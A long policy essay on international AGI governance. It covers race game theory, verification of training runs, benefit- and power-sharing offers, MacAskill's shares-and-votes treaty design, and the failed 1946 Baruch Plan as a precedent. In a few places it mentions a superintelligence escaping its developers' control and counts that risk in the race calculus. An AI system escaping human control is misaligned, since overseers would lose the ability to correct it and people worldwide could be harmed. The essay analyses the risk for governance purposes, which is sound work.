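Last, Katzke and Futerman argue that states can avoid the race. They consider it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Many people instead think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0.

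Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could survive with imperfect inspections.

This result depends on invented numbers, though. If holding back together were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back too. If winning alone were worth more than holding back together, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. A government could see the game that way if it is confident of winning without a war, an accident or a coup, or if its AI companies push it to keep going for commercial reasons.

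In another of their examples, a rational government builds superintelligence even though it believes there is a 10 percent chance that the system would escape its control. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. The same government should hold back if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese program to below 10 percent, or if racing added more than ten percentage points of risk from war or dictatorship.

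Inspections may be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI because of its huge data centers, but concede that this could change if developers learned to train across many sites or with far fewer chips. The most capable models are also commercial products, so it is difficult to distinguish a dangerous project from a company's next release. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to chips, and would ban groups of more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. That is far more intrusive than watching data centers from space. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about governments' motives, arguing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

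Katzke and Futerman compare racing with holding back, and do not consider a leader that promises to share. In their example, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0 points. If it could count on 2 points instead, from access or dividends, holding back would be its best choice whatever the rival did, and it would have less reason to attack. But the promise works only if that state believes it before AGI exists, when it still has to decide whether to race.

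### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that nobody has yet established:

- **Would superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?** If not, both the urgency of a national program and the danger of a preventive war shrink, and the case for competing companies or worldwide shareholding improves.
- **How long would a leader stay ahead after it slowed down?** Seven months might cover some safety tests. It would not cover years of research and a negotiation with rivals.
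- **How likely is it that developers will lose control of a superintelligence, and would extra time help?** If the chance is high and a few months make little difference, limits on development look better than any of the plans to build it.
- **How much do partners slow a project down or weaken its security?** Belfield and MacAskill need this cost to be smaller than the gain from allied chips, researchers and money.
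- **Can inspectors detect a forbidden training run?** Treaties to limit development depend on it, and a state that doubts it has a reason to build first.
- **Do leading states keep promises to share once they no longer need their partners?** The build-first route needs the answer to be yes often enough for rivals to stake their security on it.

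## What could be offered to allies and rivals?

A promise to share AGI later can discourage a race only if other countries want what the leader promises. The possible offers range from selling access to the systems, which would require the leader to give up almost nothing, to joint physical control, which would prevent it from running them alone. No government has made any of these offers for AGI, so the last column of the table is an inference about how recipients would behave.

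### Offers from weakest to strongest

| Offer | What the recipient gains | What the leader gives up | Would the recipient still have reason to build its own system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Use of the systems, on terms the leader sets | Almost nothing, since it earns money and can cut off any customer | Yes, if it can afford to, because the leader could end the service in a dispute |
| Revenue share | Money to spend on anything | Part of its income, for as long as it keeps paying | Yes for a rival; most poor countries never had the option |
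| Non-voting equity | A lasting claim on profits | Similar income, with more difficulty stopping the payments | Slightly less, because a competing system would hurt its own investment |
| Voting equity | Returns, information and a vote that a majority owner can override | Some secrecy and speed | Less for an ally, about the same for a rival |
| Veto over major decisions | The right to stop a deployment or a release of the weights | The right to make those decisions alone | Much less for an ally; a rival would still worry that the leader might ignore the veto |
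| Joint physical control | The ability to stop the system whatever the leader wants | The ability to run the system alone | Least of all, provided the leader has no hidden copy of the weights |

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which shifts it. Justen counts model weights and a veto over the most important decisions as power sharing. Money usually counts as a benefit, but a very large payment that the giver can't take back begins to resemble power sharing, presumably because a government can spend it on weapons or data centers. Justen thinks the United States might have to share power to persuade another state to give up something as valuable as its own advanced AI program.

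Paid access suits the leader partly because the leader can adjust much more than the price. It could sell a narrow model for healthcare instead of a general one, or a general model that is one to three generations old. It could also monitor requests, slow the service down, or limit how many copies a customer runs at once. Each of these measures makes access safer to sell but less useful to a government that wants to rely on it.

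*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) warns that a country could build its public services around a foreign AI system, and the supplier could then threaten to withdraw it unless the country changed some unrelated policy. A country that planned on receiving benefits and lost them could end up worse off than if nobody had promised any. Price is another obstacle, since in January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average monthly income in low-income countries. But Dennis and colleagues also point out that software spreads easily and prices have been falling, so markets might deliver much of this benefit without an international agreement.

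Cash is more flexible, because the recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else. Judging by foreign aid budgets, though, voters will not agree to give much. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid, and only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that in 2023. One way around this problem is to make the promise before the money exists. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would commit to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. OpenAI initially had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and would have sent the excess to its nonprofit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to move away from this arrangement to attract investors.

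Shares would be somewhat harder to take back than annual payments, because the recipient would own something. One option is a fund, run by one or more governments, that buys shares in AI companies and their suppliers and pays out the dividends internationally. Its income would rise with the companies' profits, and so probably with the disruption that AI causes, making it a kind of insurance against that disruption. But the majority owner could reinvest every year's profit and pay no dividend. Foreign owners without votes could not stop this, and even if they had votes, the majority owner could outvote them on ordinary decisions.

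A leading state could also share what goes into making AI, such as chips, data, training methods and skilled staff. This is the riskiest kind of benefit for the build-first route, because it helps the recipient build its own AGI, which the offer is meant to make unnecessary. In some models of AI competition that Dennis and colleagues cite, sharing technology draws a lagging country into a race it would otherwise have avoided, by improving its chance of winning. Renting out chips through the cloud would be safer, since the provider could check whether a customer seems to be training a high-risk model. Chips alone are of limited use to a country that is short of engineers.

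A leader might make any of these offers out of self-interest. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the leader also has a moral reason to make them, because everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whoever invented it. Their five arguments concern human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, the shared knowledge that inventors build on, and injustice in the world economy. They admit that some of these arguments have limits. For instance, the argument from human rights loses force once people have what they need for a decent life.

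Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask for more than an opportunity to benefit, so selling access at a price most people can't pay would presumably not be enough. A share of the profits might be enough, even without votes, because they distinguish the claim to benefit from a right to a say in how a technology is governed. They think this right to a say probably exists for many advanced technologies, but they do not try to establish it.

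### MacAskill's shares and votes

MacAskill's design, published in a January 2026 Forethought note, gives different groups of countries different combinations of these offers. He wants governments to agree on it before AGI exists, but a leading state could propose the same terms afterwards. The founders would hold 67 percent of the equity (52 for the United States and 15 for the other eight). Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that accept the project's limits on training AI elsewhere and don't attack its members. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. Under the draft treaty, the only companies invited to become members are those worth more than $1 trillion.

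The voting rules draw on Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. Intelsat's first agreements, in 1964, gave the United States 60.1 percent of the vote and guaranteed that its share would not fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote.

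MacAskill would also tie votes to equity. If every share voted, nothing could pass without the United States, because the other shareholders together would have only 48 percent. To pass a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds of the votes, as well as the agreement of five of the other founders. Major decisions include deployment, the release of weights, which company builds the AI, and what limits to put on the values the company gives it.

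The other eight founders' 15 points would be just enough to let the nine founders together pass major decisions over everyone else's objections. MacAskill would invite China to join as an ordinary member. Even if China bought all 23 percent for sale, its allotment as a country in good standing would bring it to only about 24 percent, and blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes.

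The smaller founders would also have little formal weight beyond their place in the founder count. MacAskill does not specify how they would divide their 15 percent, but their average holding would be under 2 percent. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. If the smaller founders split their share in proportion to their economies, New Zealand would probably fall short.

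Countries in good standing would share their 10 percent, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. If 190 countries qualified, Nigeria, with roughly 230 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, would receive about 0.17 percent of the project. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid out all of it, Nigeria would get about $1.7 billion a year, or $7 per person. The reserve would become important to poor countries only if AGI made the project far more profitable than that.

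MacAskill has become less confident that governments should start such a project. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's republished version of the note, he explains that he now thinks a software-only intelligence explosion is more likely to be muted and ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. He also concedes that the voting shares he proposes underrepresent most of the world's population, but doubts that the United States would accept a smaller share.

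### What if companies buy the shares?

MacAskill does not say whether the companies' non-voting shares would count towards the total used to calculate a two-thirds majority. If they don't, and companies buy the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of every 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent. It would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, restrained only by the requirement that five other founders agree.

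This would happen only if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points, which seems unlikely if other governments also want shares. But the United States might start out in the same position. On the project's first day, all the shares for sale would still be unsold, and if unsold shares don't count either, the United States would again hold 52 of 77 votes.

The draft treaty also leaves unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing would carry votes. It sets votes in proportion to equity, but lists influence over decisions as a benefit only members receive. If those shares had no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 percentage points of equity to give the United States two thirds of the votes.

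| Shares that carry votes | Votes per 100 shares | US share of the vote | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 that companies own | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| All except both of these groups | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The founder rule therefore matters a great deal, and the draft treaty omits it. MacAskill includes the rule in the summary of his proposal and in the explanation of the voting rules, but the treaty text in the appendix requires only two thirds of the vote share, even for amendments. With 67.5 percent, the United States could by itself amend the treaty, decide which countries are in good standing, or transfer the project's intellectual property to an American company. The draft also omits the kill switches and divided weights.

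This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill calls the appendix a plain English version of his proposal and expects many of the details to be wrong. Adding the founder rule to the treaty would largely solve the problem, as long as the United States could not then remove it without the other founders' consent. Intelsat's method would also work. It required a set number of votes beyond the American ones for major decisions, so the United States could not pass them alone, however large its share.

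A treaty could also fix each country's percentage of the vote, regardless of who bought the other shares. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends fixed voting power because, if votes were based on population, a country could use AGI to add citizens very quickly, including digital ones, and take over the project.

### The conditions attached

Almost everything in MacAskill's offer depends on members promising not to compete. They would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project could move this limit as algorithms improved. The initial limit is a thousand times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for their ban on superintelligence, so it would permit far larger commercial models.

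To stay in good standing, non-members would also need permission to train above the limit, and they would have to refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. In return they would receive:

- part of the project's profits;
- the right to buy access to some of its models and to trade in AI products;
- a commitment that it would not use AI to violate their sovereignty;
- a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, which the draft does not define.

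Members would get these benefits, a say in decisions, and permission to buy the best chips.

Countries that refused the conditions would lose all AI-related trade. Once AGI could do most economic work, that might amount to a general embargo, so the offer is partly a threat. Other proposals also combine rewards with exclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which a state earns certification partly by restricting trade in AI products with uncertified states, while sharing AI technology helps to attract countries that are not at the forefront. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project alongside a global moratorium, with benefits for every country that signs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises the milder possibility that countries accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI could join a shared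 project and use its safe systems.

These conditions would restrict some countries much more than others. Most governments have no plans to train a model at that scale and would give up only the option of doing so later. China would need a US-controlled body's permission for its companies to train their largest models. Poorer countries might still object to other terms. Dennis and colleagues warn that a ban on developing competing models, or a duty to use one company's cloud, could keep a country from building its own expertise. They also describe how a leading state could make a bad deal look generous by restricting trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offering to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions.

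### Why allies and rivals want different things

Most American allies could not build a leading AI system alone, and many already rely on the United States for military protection. They would mainly worry about missing out on the income and having no influence over a technology their economies depend on. European governments that joined Intelsat mainly gained access to the technology and a say in how the system was run. Voting shares and a limited veto would address similar concerns about AGI. An ally might accept being outvoted on most questions because it expects the United States to remain friendly and has other ways to complain.

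Allies also have some reason to fear domination, so MacAskill expects them to insist on safeguards. But a government that already trusts American security guarantees may accept another guarantee as part of the deal. Justen suggests offering money and stronger protection to important suppliers such as Taiwan in return for secure supplies of chips and tighter export controls against competitors.

China has its own AI companies and nuclear weapons, and dividends would not resolve its reasonable concern about what the United States would do with a decisive advantage. Justen considers what might happen if Washington wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. Without a real share of power, Beijing might worry that the United States would break any agreement, keep complete control of the technology and leave China with little in return.

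*AGI and World Government* similarly recommends giving excluded countries major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. If progress after AGI is fast enough, the first project to build it could become a world government in practice, and excluded countries that saw this coming might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. But Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project, so a rival such as China would receive assurances without the votes to enforce them.

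Other assurances might help with fears that money doesn't address. According to Justen, the United States could share AI designed for defense, such as tools for protecting computer networks or detecting biological weapons. It could make verifiable commitments not to build systems with certain offensive abilities, or build systems that refuse commands to threaten other states. It could also guarantee how specific people would be treated, such as the leaders of a foreign ruling party. But a rival would have to trust software written by its adversary, and better missile defenses could weaken the nuclear deterrence that both sides rely on.

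An offer that reassures a rival may disadvantage an ally. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, even though the project would depend on Taiwanese chips. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for providing chip factories. It would not be one of the nine founders, so under the founder rule it would have less influence than New Zealand.

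The prospect of large US benefits for slowing down could also lead governments to speed up first, Justen warns, to improve their bargaining position. MacAskill's 10 percent reserve avoids some of this because it pays countries by population, not by the size of the AI program they give up. But that also makes it a weak offer to China, whose 0.9 percent share would bring in $9 billion if the project distributed $1 trillion in a year. That is unlikely to persuade a government that believes its security is at stake.

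### If the offer comes after the lead is won

Once the leading state had AGI, it would depend less on what other countries supply. It would mostly need them not to steal the weights, attack the project or build dangerous systems of their own. That would change the offers it was willing to make.

Financial offers might become more generous. Forethought points out that countries can agree more easily when even a small fraction of the benefits is worth an enormous amount. A government with trillions of dollars in new income could give away a tenth of it and still be far richer than before, and it would have a strong reason to keep other countries from taking desperate measures. But those countries would have lost the chance to invest while shares were cheap and the outcome uncertain. The leader would no longer need their money for training runs, so it could refuse to sell shares or charge a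 price that reflected its success.

A country would probably offer others less control over AGI once it had built it. When the United States negotiated the first Intelsat agreements, everyone expected its technological lead to diminish. American officials accepted that they would have to renegotiate later in return for favorable terms at the start, and the final agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40 percent. Forethought recognizes that the United States might be less willing to make that trade over AGI if it expected its dominance to grow. European governments had also considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realized they lacked the technology. After AGI, more governments might have no credible alternative to the leader's terms.

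If the United States gained an extremely dominant position, its assurances would become more valuable to rivals but harder to believe. Dennis and colleagues think it might then offer competitors limited and conditional benefits, to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. But its dominance could make those promises worthless. Justen expects that advanced AI might eventually let the leading state break almost any commitment with little penalty. Merely believing that this had happened could lead other governments to refuse deals they would otherwise want.

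A leading state that intends to share AGI would do better to publish the ownership percentages, voting rules and conditions early, so that other countries could judge the offer while they still had AI programs to return to if the leader changed the terms.

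## What happened when the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly?

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic plants, its knowledge and eventually its bombs to an international authority, once other countries had accepted strict controls. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. The two governments did not agree on the sequence, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

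The American offer is the closest precedent for building AGI as a national program and opening it to international ownership afterwards. A national project had succeeded, and the government that owned it then offered international ownership as well as access.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Truman's advisers disagreed about whether to approach Moscow. Secretary of War Henry Stimson distrusted the Soviets, but he thought that unless Washington offered them full partnership they would start "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", according to a history from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. Secretary of State James Byrnes took the opposite view. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada endorsed international control, reasoning that there was no adequate defense against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly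 on it. Two months later the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a plan.

Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee that prepared the American position. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied the nuclear physics, and the other three were executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. The consultants finished what is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report in under eight weeks.

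Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, rejected the obvious solution of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check. Much of the work is nearly identical for peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters. The group doubted that good scientists would want such a job, and thought that each country's suspicion of the others would give it a reason to cheat.

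The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the refineries and production plants, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors, make medical and industrial isotopes and later generate power, under license and with fuel treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. This would make cheating much easier to spot, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

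The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. The consultants acknowledged that a United Nations guard could not stop a strong host country from seizing the plants on its territory, but other countries would have similar plants on their own soil and could seize those in response. They also acknowledged that, until the plants were spread out, other countries' only protection would be American good intentions or a secret program of their own.

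### A schedule without dates

Barnard and colleagues thought the American monopoly would end within five to twenty years anyway, so sharing would only end it sooner. They put raw materials first, because every later step depended on controlling uranium, then production plants, and then explosives.

The United States would also share information in stages. Negotiators would need some secret theory to understand the proposal, and Acheson's committee estimated that this theory might shorten a rival's five-year bomb program by as much as one year. The Authority would get industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and bomb designs only at the last stage.

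The consultants assured American readers that the plants and stockpiles would stay in the United States during the transition, leaving it "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed. Acheson's committee added that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but not when it proposed the plan or even when the Authority opened. The committee left the date to the American government, which made the offer safer for the United States but gave Moscow no commitment it could hold Washington to.

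### What Baruch changed

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, trusting him to defend American interests. Baruch addressed the commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) keeps the Authority and most of its powers but is looser about mines, which the Authority would bring under its "dominion" in ways that could vary with local conditions.

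Baruch's main addition was a set of treaty penalties for five offenses, including illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material and seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto sanctions. Baruch wanted no veto for a country that broke this treaty. He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for debate.

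The order of events in his plan was roughly this:

1. Governments would negotiate a treaty, and the United States would release enough information for them to understand it.
2. They would ratify it, and the Authority would start work, with control of uranium and thorium among its earliest jobs.
3. The controls and penalties would come into effective operation.
4. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the existing ones "pursuant to the terms of the treaty", and see that the Authority had the full production know-how.

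The United States would also hand over control of its own activities in steps, but Baruch gave no dates. Before the Americans had to stop making bombs, the Soviet Union would have to let foreign geologists survey its territory, give up its uranium, end its own bomb project and accept sanctions it could not block.

The clause barring vetoes probably did more to hinder negotiation than to add security. Even if the Soviet Union had vetoed its own punishment by the United Nations, other countries could still have built bombs in the plants on their own soil, which was the protection the consultants relied on. Baruch replied that the public would not trust a treaty without penalties.

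### Gromyko reverses the order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a different treaty on 19 June. Countries would outlaw making or using atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Only the United States had any stocks, so the three-month deadline would have affected no other country. Gromyko proposed to deal with peaceful uses of atomic energy separately.

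The Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to pressure other countries, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was certain that no other country could arm itself against the United States, a remark quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Gromyko's draft included no inspections that could give Truman that certainty. At the end of July, Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He said the Security Council could impose sanctions, according to a report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

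| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work? | The Authority | The Authority | National governments, for peaceful uses |
| How would others detect cheating? | Any such work outside the Authority is a violation | The same | No inspections in the draft treaty |
| Who punishes violators? | Left open, though other countries could respond with their own plants | Penalties fixed in the treaty, with no veto | National courts, and the Security Council with its veto |
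| When does bomb production stop? | At a stage to be decided | After controls and penalties work | When the treaty takes effect |
| What happens to existing bombs? | No country owns any once the plan is fully operating | Disposal at the end, on terms still to be written | Destruction within three months |

Each country's proposal made the other bear the risk during the transition. Baruch's would have left the Soviet Union unarmed and open to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs without any way to check that the Soviet Union was not building some.

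### The vote and the Soviet bomb

The commission adopted a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto, and reporters expected him to oppose the plan in the Security Council (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). When Truman accepted Baruch's resignation, he called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" (Truman, 1947, *Letter Accepting Resignation*). But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and it had failed by early 1947, according to OSTI.

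The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, less than three and a half years after the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The American monopoly had ended sooner than the consultants' lowest estimate.

The Soviet bomb also came before the United States could have finished handing over its program. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Baruch's delegation in August 1946 that the stages of the handover would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. If they had started on the day of the vote, they would have ended in December 1951 at the earliest. A treaty might have stopped the Soviet project, but Stalin would have had to abandon a bomb that was less than three years away in return for an American promise that would take at least five years to carry out.

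### Was the offer sincere?

The best evidence on American intentions is in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's published diplomatic documents. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record a discussion on 22 August between Baruch's delegation and American military representatives. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made "no definite commitment" to destroy its bombs, and worried that the public believed it had. John Hancock, a delegate, admitted that they had not settled whether any bombs should exist at the end of the process. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another delegate, doubted that other countries would accept this and suggested that the bombs pass from American trusteeship to a UN force before being destroyed.

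Kenney also suggested that the Military Staff Committee, through which the great powers' officers advise the Security Council, should decide when each stage was complete. He liked this idea partly because it would retain the veto. That would have let Washington keep its bombs for as long as it liked by refusing to certify a stage. The Americans were considering this veto over their own handover while asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment. The idea was not official policy, and Hancock was unsure whether to raise it formally.

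The meeting also produced some evidence of good faith. The delegation had no alternative plan, and Eberstadt opposed even discussing one, because people might think that the United States had deliberately made an offer the Soviets would refuse and really wanted an atomic alliance against them. Groves's advice was consistent with either good or bad faith. He wanted to give Moscow every chance to understand and accept the plan, but added that a refusal would then win support from the world, and American scientists in particular, for whatever Washington did next.

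There is less evidence that the United States was flexible. Truman told reporters on 20 June that "of course there will be negotiation" (Truman Library transcript, 1946). But two months later Hancock told the officers that the delegation did not intend to compromise on basic principles, and that he had carefully avoided the word "compromise" when answering Gromyko.

American actions outside the talks did not help the negotiations. That spring, Time reported that officials valued the bomb as a restraint on Soviet policy and meant to "wait & see". The United States went on making bombs and tested two at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. In a letter that month, reprinted by History Matters, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace warned Truman that these actions, along with bomber production and foreign air bases, must look to other countries like "lip service to peace". Truman (1946) had asked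 Congress in February for an atomic law that would let the United States carry out international agreements at once, but the act he signed on 1 August ended atomic cooperation even with Britain, America's wartime partner.

The Americans were most likely sincere about the parts of the offer they had worked out, such as the Authority and its control of uranium. But they had not decided what they would do with the bombs at the end, which was the most important part for a country asked to disarm first.

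### Would another schedule have worked?

Barnard and colleagues thought many schedules would work equally well technically, and they expected governments to negotiate which one to use. So the United States could have offered, for example, to stop making new bombs as soon as countries ratified the treaty, while keeping its existing ones until the controls worked. It would still have had a monopoly, and Moscow would have received an early concession that outsiders could partly check by watching the plants.

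The Senate had to approve any treaty, which limited what Washington could offer. Baruch reported that Senators Connally and Vandenberg were emphatic about proceeding by stages. A schedule that satisfied Gromyko might well have failed in the Senate.

The Soviet position moved a little. On 7 November 1946 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov cabled Stalin from the UN talks and proposed adding an institution for international control, which the Security Council would create. The cable is in the Digital Archive's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Atomic Archive's verdict that neither side "budged an inch" in those six months is therefore a little harsh. But Molotov's version would presumably have kept the veto, and the dispute over whether a weapons ban or international control should come first continued. In November 1948 a draft directive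 to Soviet delegates described production quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

Chace (1996), the most optimistic historian here, thinks in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded. That depends on Stalin having been willing to accept some version of the plan. According to the Digital Archive, Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Oppenheimer had doubts before Baruch spoke. According to Hancock (1946), in *Memorandum of Conversation*, Oppenheimer thought in April 1946 that the system was "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet one, but still wanted to make an honorable proposal to find out whether the Soviets would cooperate.

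We can't tell from the Soviet documents whether an earlier approach would have gone better. Historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, discusses papers from Stalin's personal files, but most of them concern the last three months of 1946. By then both governments had defended their positions in public for months. The papers show much less about how Stalin would have answered a private offer of partnership in September 1945, which is closer to what Stimson wanted. I suspect he would have refused any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet territory, but better terms would at least have made the refusal more damaging to him.

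Which explanation is right matters for the build-first route. If Stalin would have rejected everything, the failure shows mainly that some rivals cannot be persuaded. If he objected to disarming first, any leading state that keeps its own system until others comply will face the same objection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use the comparison, cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that favors a version of the second explanation, concluding that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

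### Where the comparison with AI holds

Of the problems in the atomic negotiations, the disagreement over who would act first applies most directly to AGI. A leading state with AGI would want to see that rivals had stopped their own projects before it gave up control, and the rivals would want it to give up control first. Its lead would also shrink while they argued. If the transfer were scheduled to take longer than the lead would last, rivals would be waiting for something they could soon build themselves.

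AI also shares the dual-use problem of nuclear energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that many atomic proposals began with this problem. The same AI model can serve a hospital or an army, so a treaty against military AI alone would have the weakness that the consultants saw in a ban on bombs.

At the August 1946 meeting, General Cabell suggested distributing bomb components among several powers so that no country could use them alone. MacAskill's proposal to divide encrypted model weights among founding countries follows the same logic. The officers objected that any of the great powers could then veto the bomb's use, and that the bomb would no longer be available instantly. A project that divided its weights would have to answer both objections if it planned to use AGI for defense.

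### Where it breaks down

The comparison is weakest on copying, because a country can hand over its model weights and still keep a copy. Inspectors can check for hidden plutonium by comparing the amount surrendered with the amount a country's plants should have produced, but no such accounting would reveal a copy of the weights. Copying also makes it harder to design a handover in stages. In 1946 the United States could explain its theory early because a rival still needed years to build plants, whereas a rival that received weights would have the finished product. Baruch feared that a seized atomic plant could yield a bomb in a year. A government that seized a data center holding complete, unencrypted weights could probably run the system within days.

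AI also lacks a material like uranium. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that uses specific, unevenly distributed materials. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, since few factories can make them. Scher and colleagues' ban on unmonitored clusters of top-end chips follows the consultants in making the activity itself illegal, whatever its purpose. But an international body could have taken all the uranium in 1946 without disrupting much else, because it had few commercial uses, while chips now run a large part of the economy.

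Atomic work was harder to detect than this contrast suggests. Barnard and colleagues believed that nobody could hide the whole chain from mine to bomb, but Groves told the August meeting that it would not be difficult to hide any one of the Oak Ridge enrichment processes inside a large American factory. Control of uranium mattered so much because inspectors could not count on finding the plants.

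Private ownership is another difference. In 1946 the US government owned the bombs and the main plants, so Truman could offer them without asking shareholders. A government could offer its AGI program in the same way only if it owned the laboratories. *Silicon Sovereigns* also notes that international organizations are often badly suited to direct participation by companies, and often strongly oppose it.

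In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) notes that only the president can order an American nuclear launch, whereas the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release their models, and the harm comes later, when other people misuse them. She finds the nuclear analogy useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. Otherwise she thinks it is misdirecting AI policy, and she quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful, improvable system. Truman could negotiate over a few bombs in guarded stores, but if a president started an AGI program today, millions of people would already be using its predecessors.

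Commercial interests would also make a transfer harder for AI than for atomic technology. Barnard and colleagues expected no licensed power reactors for several years, so sharing atomic technology would have cost American firms little in current sales. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI companies make money by spreading their models widely. Their shareholders and customers would have reasons to resist a transfer.

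The same article argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. This could make an AI offer easier to carry out in stages than the atomic one. A leading state could share an older model, wait to see whether others kept their commitments, and then share a newer one, without giving up its whole advantage at once. Rivals would also see that the leader was holding back its current model, and would ask when they would get it.

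## What did Atoms for Peace give, and what did it achieve?

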